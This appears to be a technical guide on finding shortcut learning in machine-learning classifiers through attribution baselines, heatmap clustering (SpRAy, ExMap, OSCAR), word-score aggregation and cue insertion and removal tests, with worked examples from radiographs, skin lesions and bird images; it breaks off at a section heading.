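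The most reliable remedy is to obtain labels for a random sample of cases, regardless of the earlier decision. A hospital can follow up some of the patients it didn't test, and a lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, if it can bear the losses. Where nobody can observe the outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies standard measures to patients whose recovery is known and uses experts' estimates for those whose treatment made recovery impossible to observe. Labels can also come from written reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and clinical administrators inspect the cases where these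 disagree with the classifier. Labels from experts or reports can be wrong, so the review set should record where each label came from.

### Separating possible shortcuts from other errors

Many confirmed errors are not caused by a shortcut. Someone who knows the task should look at each raw input and its label before opening a heatmap, because a vivid heatmap can suggest the wrong explanation for an error with a more ordinary cause.

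Broken inputs, such as cropped images, truncated messages, columns in the wrong unit and empty fields, are usually the easiest to recognise. Lundberg and colleagues found a real example in hospital records, where a broken link between two forms had left the type of anaesthesia blank for a group of operations. The solution was to repair the link. Retraining on the blank fields could have taught the model something false.

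Wrong labels take more work to find, because somebody has to label the case again without seeing the original label or the prediction. Even a small number of them can account for a sizable share of apparent errors. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and 1% of the labels are wrong, independently of its mistakes, about 5.9% of predictions will disagree with their labels, and the classifier will be right in about one in six of those disagreements.

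In a hard case, the input contains too little evidence for anyone to be sure. If several experts disagree on a radiograph, or all of them miss a faint opacity, the difficulty of the case is enough to explain the classifier's error. But hard cases can also involve a shortcut, since a model may rely on the marker when the opacity is faint. The reviewer should therefore tag hard cases and keep them in the set.

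An error most strongly suggests a shortcut when the input is intact, the label is right and a person would find the case easy. High confidence in the wrong class makes a shortcut more likely. If a third of 60 apparent errors turn out to be broken inputs or wrong labels, the remaining 40 have only an 87% chance of including an error from a pattern that causes 5% of genuine errors. At that rate, a team that wants 60 genuine errors would need to draw about 90 apparent ones.

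### Choosing the output class and the method

An attribution explains a single number, so the team has to choose which number to explain. Sarpong and Commey use the score for a target class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. With two classes and one score, as in the radiograph example, any feature that lowers the score for disease supports "no disease". With more classes, the team can attribute the predicted class's score to see which features supported the mistake, and the true class's score to see which features supported the right answer.

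For errors, attributing the difference between the predicted class's score and the correct class's score is often more useful than attributing either score alone. If a classifier confuses pneumonia with heart failure, and a bright film adds 2 points to both scores, brightness would rank high in the attributions for either class. But it would contribute nothing to the difference, so it can't explain why the classifier chose one disease over the other. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the attributions for the difference are the attributions for one class minus those for the other. Attributions for matched correct predictions should use the same pair of classes, so that the comparison covers the same score difference.

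The attribution method depends largely on the type of model. TreeSHAP suits tree ensembles, integrated gradients suit neural networks whose gradients are available, and occlusion works when the team can see only the outputs. Grad-CAM gives a quick overview of an image, but a finer method is also needed if the cue may be small. For tables with strongly correlated columns, interventional Shapley values are preferable because conditional ones attribute some of a shortcut's effect to the relevant cue.

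Attribution methods can disagree considerably about the same case. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The team should therefore use the same class, method, baseline and settings for the whole review set, and record them, so that differences between cases come from the inputs. Running a second method on some of the cases helps to show whether a finding depends on the first method.

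### The baseline and the missing-cue problem

An absent cue gets an attribution of 0 if the baseline lacks it too, as in the earlier example of a radiograph with an opacity but no marker. The table adds two more baselines to that example, in which the score is −0.5:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attribution of the opacity | Attribution of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features absent | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
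| Training means (0.5 each) | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Decision boundary (0.44 each) | 0 | 0.83 | −1.33 |
| Both features present | 2.5 | 0 | −3 |

With the all-absent baseline, the error appears unrelated to the marker, as if the classifier had found the opacity too faint. With the training means as the baseline, the marker's absence lowered the score by 1.5, twice as much as the opacity raised it. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, warn that an all-zero baseline can mislead in this way when features are binary.

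Which cues disappear can depend on an accident of coding. Suppose the data recorded whether the marker was missing instead of whether it was present. The same classifier would then be

score = 1 + 1.5 × opacity − 3 × marker missing

and an all-zero baseline would give the missing marker −3. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes the same point with two equivalent linear models in which zero means different things. Some methods hide the choice. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), LRP implicitly uses a zero baseline, and so does multiplying the gradient by the input.

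The decision-boundary row follows a proposal by Izzo and colleagues. They choose a baseline where the model's output is exactly at the decision threshold, with each feature at a comparable point in its range. The attributions then add up to the distance from the threshold, which here is −0.5. Their method assumes continuous features, so the row is only an analogy. The computation the method needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, and they tested it on small networks. When they retrained models without the features that each baseline ranked highest, their baseline did best on credit card data, but a sample of the training data did best on synthetic data. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) also favours a baseline on the boundary, so that the sign of an attribution shows whether a feature pushed the input towards the target class.

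A sample of training inputs is the more practical default baseline for tabular data. It also suits images better than the mean image, where averaging reduces a marker that appears in various corners to a faint grey patch. A black image is a poor choice for radiographs, because an empty corner is already black and will receive no credit. A matched correct prediction gives the result in the last row of the table, but two real patients differ in anatomy as well as in the marker, so the heatmap will be noisier than that result. Text is harder still, because a word-by-word attribution can't assign credit to a word that isn't in the message, whatever the baseline.

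### Attributing the loss

With the training means as the baseline, the absent marker also gets an attribution of −1.5 in an image of a healthy patient, although it helps the classifier reach the right answer there and causes the mistake in the missed case. Attributing the loss instead of the score distinguishes the two cases, because a positive attribution then means that a feature made the prediction worse.

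For the radiograph classifier, the loss can be the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true class. Interventional Shapley values with the training images as the reference then show that the absent marker adds 0.46 to the loss in the missed case but subtracts 0.81 from it in the healthy image. The marker's attribution still depends on the baseline, because a reference with both features absent would again give it 0.

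Averages of these values can reveal a broken correlation. The marker lowers the loss by an average of 0.68 in the training data, but by only 0.10 at the hospital where it is common and unrelated to disease. The attribution alarm based on NDCG doesn't go off there. Loss attributions detect the change because they use the labels, so they can't be computed until the labels are available.

Lundberg and colleagues tried the technique in a simulated deployment. They trained a model on the first of four years of surgical records from two hospitals to predict how long each procedure would take, then ran it on the other three years. Standard TreeSHAP explains a sum of trees, but the loss is a non-linear function of that sum, so they used a different version. It compares each input with one reference input at a time, treats the features as independent and averages the results over 200 references.

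Two-thirds of the way through the data, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms. But the loss attribution of the room 6 feature changed clearly from negative to positive, meaning that the feature had started to make predictions worse. They point out that a monitor that tracks only the inputs would miss a swap between two equally busy rooms. Their plots also showed a slower change that they had not introduced. A feature that identified one type of heart procedure gradually went from lowering the loss to raising it, as new equipment and staffing made the procedure shorter.

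The model predicted a duration, and the planted fault was a corrupted input rather than a shortcut. The calculation works equally well for classifiers, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would find a shortcut in one.

### Tracing an error to the training images

Attributing the loss works for tables because the absent marker still has a column. In a photograph, nothing may correspond to the missing cue except some unremarkable pixels. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore look for the cue in the training images, where the model learned it. Their method has three steps:

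1. For the misclassified image and for every training image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters.
2. Compare the gradients by cosine similarity. If it is positive, a small training step on that training image should reduce the loss on the misclassified image as well. If it is negative, the step should increase it.
3. For the most influential training images, compute how the similarity changes with each pixel. This gives a heatmap of the training image, specific to the error under review.

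To test it, Bacha and George trained an image network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep. On test images, which had no square, the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, so a reviewer could not have learned the cause from it. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the new heatmaps highlighted the square.

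This illustration is the only evidence for errors caused by a missing cue. In a larger test, Bacha and George added a patch to varying shares of the dog images in a training set, then added the same patch to test images of ships. As more dog images had the patch, a growing share of the most strongly highlighted training pixels fell inside it. But the ship images also had the patch, so an ordinary attribution might have found it too.

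The method can also suggest that an error has a cause other than a shortcut. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a picture of both a dog and a sheep, which suggests a hard case and an ambiguous training example. Because the method needs the original training data and a gradient for every image in it, a team may want to reserve it for easy cases that the classifier got wrong and whose ordinary attributions show no obvious shortcut.

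## Finding recurring patterns across many attributions

A shortcut affects many predictions, so a reviewer can't confirm one from a single attribution. Instead, the reviewer looks for a cue that repeatedly receives credit across the review set and writes a hypothesis of the form "the model uses cue C for class K". Several methods automate part of this search by clustering heatmaps, ranking image regions or averaging word scores over a whole dataset.

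### Why a single heatmap misleads

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a heatmap can look reassuring only because the input doesn't contain the cue. If a fifth of a class's images contain the cue, there is a 33% chance that five randomly chosen heatmaps will all be of images without it.

A single heatmap can also wrongly suggest a shortcut, because attributions are noisy and the model may have used the highlighted region only in that image. Even an accurate heatmap doesn't show which property of the region mattered. If it highlights the corner of a radiograph that contains a marker, the model could be responding to the marker's shape, its brightness or the black film around it. A reviewer can tell which only by comparing images in which these properties vary.

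### From cases to a written hypothesis

A reviewer can work from cases to a hypothesis in five steps:

1. For each case, note which region, word or column contributed most to the predicted class.
2. Group the notes that might describe the same cue.
3. Define the cue so that someone could tell from the input alone whether it is present.
4. Record whether each case in the review set contains the cue, including the correct predictions, and compare its frequency between predicted classes.
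5. Ask someone who knows the task whether the cue is relevant and how it got into the data.

The third step prevents circular reasoning. If the cue were defined as "a highlighted corner", the heatmaps would confirm it by definition. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, has a strict format for this step, which gives each candidate shortcut a description, a category, a brief justification and an executable rule that returns true or false for any text. A language model proposes the candidates from training texts without using attributions, but the format works for candidates from any source.

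At the hospital where the marker is common but unrelated to disease, a reviewer who compared 60 of the invented radiograph classifier's false positives with 60 matched correct predictions would find the marker in all of the false positives and none of the matches. The marker would also be in every image of a sick patient whom the classifier detected, so it goes with the prediction of disease whether or not the prediction is right. The reviewer could write the hypothesis as "The classifier uses a bright marker in any corner of the film as evidence for disease." The record should include the counts, the sites and dates, and any rival explanation. For instance, a portable scanner might leave both a marker and a different contrast on its films, and the reviewer would have to change the inputs to find out which one the classifier uses.

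### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person need only look at a few from each. They applied it to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes, one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
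2. Shrink each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This makes images of different shapes comparable. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Inspect images and heatmaps from each cluster, and describe what they have in common.

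Spectral clustering begins with a matrix W, in which wᵢⱼ is 1 if either of heatmaps i and j is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so some of these eigenvalues are only close to 0. The number of clusters is then estimated by counting the eigenvalues before the jump to larger values, called the eigengap. For example, if four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the jump after the second value still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different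 sizes.

They examined a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local image patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network, so the scores gave no reason to suspect either model. But the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two centred on a photographer's tag near the bottom of the image, one in portrait-format and one in landscape-format photographs.

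The tag was on about a fifth of the horse images. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark, and the organisers and participants overlooked the watermark for years. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse when Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, and it predicted "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car. Clustering the photographs themselves would not have exposed the tag, because the eigenvalues from that analysis indicated only one cluster.

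The team had already found the tag by looking through heatmaps, so the deep network provides better evidence for SpRAy. This network needed square inputs, and the team had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the image's border. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence for the class. This went unnoticed in a manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes, but SpRAy revealed it through large eigengaps for the aeroplane class. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

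Eigengaps can also help a reviewer decide which classes to inspect first. A follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), scored how cleanly each class's heatmaps split into clusters. On coloured digits, the heatmaps split clearly for models that had learned the planted artefact. The paper then used the same score to look for possible artefacts in ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

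A distinct cluster is not necessarily a shortcut, since the horse-and-rider cluster was harmless. A shortcut may also be split across several clusters. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, which probably explains why the same tag formed two clusters. A cue that can appear anywhere in the image might be spread over many.

Heatmaps can also correct a false impression from counts. The deep network seemed to recognise horses better in images with hurdles, but its heatmaps centred on the jumping horse and its rider, not the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the better recognition to pose, since the hurdle photographs tended to show the horse from the front in mid-jump.

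If the data includes bounding boxes around the objects, a reviewer can also check how much of the attribution falls outside them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes such a check for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The check removes one patch at a time to see which ones matter. In some ImageNet classes, predictions for many images depended strongly on watermarks or backgrounds. This dependence varied substantially between models with the same architecture but different training, so a team can't assume that a finding about one model holds for its successor.

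Tabular data does not need to be shrunk, because each column already has its own attribution. If the radiograph features were columns in a table, with the training means as the baseline, their attributions would form four clusters. The cluster with attributions of −0.75 for the opacity and 1.5 for the marker would contain every false positive.

### Turning clusters into groups

Clusters can also stand in for missing group labels. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer) clusters the LRP heatmaps of a validation set and combines each image's cluster with its class label to form an inferred group. On Waterbirds, one group might be landbirds for which the classifier relied on water. A reviewer can then measure accuracy in each group even if no one recorded the backgrounds.

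Chakraborty and colleagues tested the groups by using them to retrain classifiers, and compared the results with those of GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters a network's internal features instead of its heatmaps. Worst-group accuracy was higher with the heatmap groups on all five datasets with a single shortcut, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. On Waterbirds it was 92.5%, compared with 91.7% for GEORGE and 92.1% with true group labels. Replacing spectral clustering with k-means, a simpler algorithm, made almost no difference there. The groups are useful for retraining, but these results are only indirect evidence that a reviewer would recognise a single cue in each group.

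### Comparing image regions across three models

Clustering leaves a person to recognise the cue, which is difficult if people can't see it. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares three models:

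- the test model, which is the classifier under review
- the attribute model, which predicts a suspected attribute, such as sex, from the same kind of image
- the baseline model, which does the same task as the test model but learned it from data in which the attribute was balanced across classes

For each model, Achara and colleagues compute heatmaps of the same test images, using Grad-CAM by default. They divide every image into regions, rank the regions by mean attribution, and take each region's median rank over all the images. This gives one ranking of regions per model.

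The test and attribute rankings might agree only because both models use the centre of the image. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the baseline model can explain. With T, A and B for the test, attribute and baseline rankings, and r for the ordinary correlation between two of them, it is

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

If r_TA is 0.7, r_TB is 0.5 and r_AB is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.63. If r_TA were 0.2 instead, the partial correlation would be 0, because the baseline would account for all the agreement. A permutation test then shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled regions give a correlation at least as strong.

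Achara and colleagues trained test models on data with very few conflicting cases. The ranges in the table cover different network architectures and ways of dividing the images:

| Images | Task | Attribute | Conflicting cases in training | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs of faces | Blond hair | Gender | 50 of 10,000 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| CheXpert, chest radiographs | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 50 of 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
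| ADNI, brain MRI scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 29 of 1,347 | 0.89 |

They then raised the share of conflicting cases in steps to 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, becoming negative on the faces and approaching zero on the radiographs. A common alternative is to test whether the attribute can be predicted from the network's internal features. That test's results changed little, with an AUC on the faces of 0.982 for the most skewed model and 0.972 for the balanced one. A network can encode an attribute without using it for the task, and OSCAR is better at distinguishing encoding from use.

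OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the partial correlation, and the claim that it can locate cues people can't see is based on this map. The evidence for that claim is stronger for faces than for medical images. On the faces, the map highlighted the lower part of the face, and reducing the weight of the highlighted regions raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. On the radiographs, the map was diffuse, and the same intervention raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network but lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in another. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the cue, but warn that the models may not work this way. They did not try the intervention on the brain scans.

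The p-values can also make an agreement look more significant than it is, because the test shuffles regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar attributions, especially when Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map. OSCAR also requires labels for the attribute, so it can test and locate a suspected shortcut but can't reveal an attribute nobody thought of.

### Collecting candidate words from text

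Words recur across texts, but their positions vary, so attributions for text are easier to compare by word. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) combined each word's attribution scores across a whole corpus. They studied classifiers based on BERT, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and filtered the words in three steps.

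They first average each word's score over all its occurrences, weighted by the probability of the predicted class. Rare words can get high averages by accident, so the final importance subtracts a penalty:

importance = log(I) − λ / log(1 + c)

Here I is the word's normalised average score, c is the number of times it occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.44λ for a word that occurs once and 0.22λ for one that occurs 100 times.

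Next, they run the same classifier on a second corpus and look for words that matter much more in the first. "Good" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only in reviews of films. This comparison also picks out legitimate words that belong to one subject, such as "delicious". Finally, they therefore replace each remaining word with synonyms and discard the word if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. In one product review, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" changed the prediction from positive to negative.

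Three crowd workers judged each of the top 50 words after every step. The table gives the share they considered irrelevant to the sentiment:

| Reviews | Word scores alone | After comparing corpora | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Local businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Word scores alone mostly returned legitimate sentiment words for films and businesses, so a reviewer who skipped the later steps would have had to sort through a long list. The kitchen list included many brand names, such as Cuisinart and Pyrex. The percentages measure whether the words are relevant to the task, not how strongly the classifier depends on them.

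A test with known shortcuts gives a better idea of what the method can find. The classifier distinguished surgeons from physicians by their biographies, in data with few female surgeons or male physicians. The method's top 10 words included 6 of the 12 gendered words that the classifier should have ignored, such as "she" and "mr.", and its top 50 included 9 of them.

Most of these experiments used attention weights as scores, which the network uses to combine information from different words, rather than attributions relative to a baseline. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with integrated gradients and found similar shares in the top 50, 34% for films and 60% for businesses. Their experiments covered only single words, so finding a shortcut based on the length or layout of a message would require a different search. *UNMASK* includes structural patterns among its candidates.

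### Classifiers that read both image and text

A classifier that receives a radiograph and a written report could rely on a shortcut in either. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, describe counterfactual modality attribution, which divides the credit between the two inputs and flags cases where the division is unusual. It first searches for a small edit to the image, the text or both that changes the predicted class. It then computes the score v for the original prediction with each combination of original and edited inputs:

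- image contribution = v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)
- text contribution = v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)
- interaction = v(both original) − v(original image, edited text) − v(edited image, original text) + v(both edited)

Suppose the score is 3.5 with both originals, 2.5 with only the original image, −1.5 with only the original text and −2 with neither. The image then contributes 4.5, the text 0.5 and the interaction 0.5, which add up to the full change of 5.5. The method flags the input if these three contributions are far from most of those in a reference population. The reviewer can then inspect the edits. In one example, a classifier predicted a collapsed lung although the report ruled it out. The image accounted for 86.8% of the attribution, and removing a region with a tube changed the prediction.

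Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in two datasets. One paired handwritten digits with short text records. The other, OpenI, contained chest radiographs with reports, and the shortcut was a hospital marker on the image. They tested only cases in which the classifier had followed the planted cue against the other evidence. The review threshold is the share of the reference population that may be at least as unusual as a flagged input:

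| Review threshold | Digits, image shortcut flagged | Digits, text shortcut flagged | Radiographs, image shortcut flagged | False alarms (digits, radiographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.1% | 61.9% | 93.3% | 0%, 0% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 73.8% | 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 81.0% | 100% | 4.4%, 6.7% |

Each group had at most 15 digit inputs or 10 radiographs. The new method raised no false alarms on 15 shortcut-free digit inputs and 10 shortcut-free radiographs, but with samples this small, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as 18% and 26%, at 95% confidence. An existing method, InterSHAP, separated shortcut cases from the rest about equally well. The new method's main advantage is that its edits closely matched the location of the planted cues.

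As with attribution drift, a shortcut that is already common in the reference data could go unnoticed. The planted image cues appeared in only 2% of the digit inputs and 6% of the radiograph studies. Clustering would be better suited to finding a marker on half of all films, because it can find common patterns as well as rare ones.

### What the reviewer has to supply

Clustering is the natural starting point for images when nobody has a suspect, while OSCAR is more useful once the team suspects a recorded attribute. The methods also differ in the data and labour they require:

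| Method | Data and models | Work for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Heatmaps for many images of a class; access to the model's internals for LRP; no cue labels | Interpret each cluster and decide whether its cue is relevant |
| ExMap | Heatmaps and class labels for a validation set; access to the model's internals for LRP; no cue labels | Check what the images in each inferred group have in common |
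| OSCAR | Labels for the suspected attribute; enough balanced data to train two more models; images with roughly the same alignment | Name the attribute in advance and interpret the map of regions |
| Word aggregation | Word scores for a corpus; a second corpus for the same task; a source of synonyms | Decide which of the remaining words are relevant |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | Class scores, but no access to the model's internals; generative models for images and text; a reference population; 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor | Inspect the flagged cases and judge whether the edits are realistic |

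## Testing a suspected shortcut by changing the input

Even a regular pattern in the attributions gives the team only a hypothesis about what the classifier uses. To test it, the team can change the suspected cue in real inputs, leave everything else the same, and check whether the predictions change. Occlusion also changes inputs, but it doesn't target a particular cue. A proper test starts from the written definition of the cue, uses inputs that weren't used to form the hypothesis, and includes a control.

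### Adding the cue

The main measure is the flip rate. The team takes inputs that lack the cue and that the classifier doesn't assign to the class the cue supposedly indicates. It adds the cue to each one and counts how many move to that class. For a cue C and a class K,

flip rate = P(prediction for x with C added is K | x lacks C and prediction for x is not K)

The formula excludes inputs that the classifier already assigns to K, since they can't switch to K. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) call the result the spurious score in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They count a model as reliant on a cue if its score is above 0.85 and as free of the cue if its score is below 0.1.

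In a hypothetical example, a team tests a neural network on 200 radiographs that have no marker, all of which the network classifies as negative. The team adds a marker to one copy of each image and, as a control, a blank patch of the same size in the same place to another copy.

| Edit to the same 200 images | Turned positive | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker added | 130 | 65% | 58% to 72% |
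| Blank patch added | 6 | 3% | 1% to 6% |

At least 124 images turned positive with the marker but not with the blank patch, so covering that part of the film explains very little of the effect. Seventy images stayed negative with the marker, so the network doesn't rely on it alone. The 65% rate falls between the two limits Adebayo and colleagues set, but it is ample evidence that the network uses the marker.

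The flip rate also depends on how close the inputs are to the decision threshold. The two-feature classifier from earlier sections, with score = −2 + 1.5 × opacity + 3 × marker, has a flip rate of 100%. For a healthy patient, adding the marker raises the score from −2 to 1. If the marker's weight were 1.9, the score would rise only to −0.1 and no healthy patient would flip, even though the marker would still move the score more than an opacity does. The average change in score is therefore worth recording next to the flip rate.

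The team should also report the results separately for each true class. A flip on a healthy patient's film is a new false positive, while a flip on the film of a sick patient whom the classifier had missed corrects the prediction for the wrong reason.

### Removing the cue

The reverse test uses inputs that contain the cue and that the classifier assigns to the cue's class. The team removes the cue and measures the share of inputs that the classifier no longer assigns to that class. A high share is evidence of a shortcut, but a low share doesn't rule one out, because other features of the input may be enough to produce the same prediction.

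Suppose the constant in the two-feature classifier were −1 instead of −2. Sick patients with a marker would score 3.5. Removing the marker would lower their scores to 0.5, which is still positive, so their predictions would not change. But adding a marker to a healthy patient's film would raise the score from −1 to 2 and cause a false positive every time.

Both tests work on text and tables too. A reviewer can insert a brand name into product reviews and use a neutral word of similar frequency as the control. In a table, the reviewer can change the values in the suspected column, then make a change of similar size to another column that should be equally irrelevant.

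### Edits that create unnatural inputs

An edit can change a prediction simply because the edited input is unlike anything in the training data, as with the grey squares used in occlusion. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and changing one column of a table can produce a record of a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Copying real markers from other films is safer than drawing them. For removing markers, inpainting, which uses a generative network to fill a hole with plausible pixels, is usually better than a grey box. The team should also apply the same editing method to places without the cue, to measure the effect of the editing itself.

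Some cues can't be edited without also changing features the classifier is supposed to use. Sharpening a radiograph, for example, also changes the texture of the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) shows that such cues occur in real collections. Its networks, which each detect one kind of cue, could tell COVID-19-positive from negative radiographs by sharpness or contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

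For a cue like sharpness, the team can look for natural pairs, such as films of the same patient taken on two scanners on the same day. It can also test a whole region instead of a single cue. Haynes used an occlusion test to measure how much COVID-19 classifiers depended on areas outside the lungs. Classifiers pretrained on other chest X-rays depended on those areas less than classifiers pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Such a test can show roughly where a shortcut is without identifying it.

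### The colour patch on skin-lesion images

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, ran insertion, removal and control tests on a skin cancer classifier. The images came from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A coloured patch (a calibration chart beside the lesion) appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard image network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, using a probability threshold of 0.4 for calling a lesion malignant.

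For the insertion test, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 images. For the removal test, they replaced patches with skin generated by an inpainting network trained only on patch-free images.

| Test images | Edit | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | Patch inserted | 88.6% | 19.1% |
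| Benign, with patch | Patch replaced by inpainted skin | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | Random area inpainted | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Benign, no patch | Random area inpainted | 53.7% | 55.9% |

Inserting a patch changed the prediction from malignant to benign in 69.5% of the 361 images. The classifier had already missed some of these lesions, so the flip rate as defined above is higher, about 78%. Removing patches changed the prediction for only 21.1% of the benign images, because most contained enough other evidence of being benign.

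Nauta and colleagues found that the classifier missed about one in ten malignant lesions without a patch and about four in five with one. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports this finding backwards, citing them for the claim that the classifier fails to detect 68% of malignant cases when the patch is absent.

The controls make other explanations less likely. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted the area that an inserted patch would have covered, the probabilities hardly changed, so the patch wasn't just hiding something important. Removing patches made the classifier more inclined to answer "malignant", but inpainting random areas made it slightly more inclined to answer "benign", so the inpainting itself can't explain the removal result. The random inpainting also pointed to ruler marks as a possible shortcut. They are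 more common beside malignant lesions, and in a few images the probability of cancer dropped when the inpainting covered them.

But the insertion test may overstate the shortcut. Nauta and colleagues trained a second network on images with all the patches removed, so it could not learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Inserting patches still changed its prediction for 33.5% of the malignant images. They suspect that the patches made its predictions unreliable because its training images had contained none. The original network's training images contained thousands of patches, but none beside a malignant lesion, so some of its changed predictions may have a similar cause.

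### Comparing errors without changing the input

If the input can't be edited cleanly, the team can compare the error rate on cases where the suspected shortcut points to the wrong class with the rate on other cases of the same true class. For example, if the classifier seems to treat a marker as a sign of disease, the team compares error rates for healthy patients with and without the marker, then does the same for sick patients. This observational test uses only real inputs, but one group may be harder to classify for other reasons.

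The skin-lesion results show how large that bias can be. The classifier was right on 99.9% of benign images with a patch and 53.7% of those without one, a gap of 46 percentage points, but removing the patches lowered accuracy by only 21 points. Nauta and colleagues think patches may be more common beside lesions that are clearly benign, which could explain the other 25 points.

Matching for difficulty reduces the bias. Le and colleagues did this with Waterbirds by placing the same birds on both backgrounds. An image network recognised 91% of waterbirds on water but 46% of the same birds on land. When they trained the network on data in which bird and background were unrelated, it recognised 83% on water and 84% on land, so the land backgrounds weren't harder in themselves.

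Production data rarely contains the same case with and without the cue, so the team can instead compare cases of similar difficulty from the same site and device, using grades from experts who haven't seen the predictions. Suppose a network wrongly flags 30% of hard healthy films and 5% of easy ones, whether or not they have a marker. If 80% of the healthy films with a marker are hard, compared with 20% of those without, the network wrongly flags 25% of the first group and 10% of the second. The marker appears to cause errors, but among films of the same grade, the error rate is the same with or without it.

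When the original data contains no conflicting cases, as with the ISIC patches, the team has to look for them in data from another source. A drop in accuracy on the new data is consistent with a shortcut, but it can also come from different patients, equipment or definitions of the disease. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the same spurious correlation may hold in both datasets.

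### The COVID-19 radiograph study

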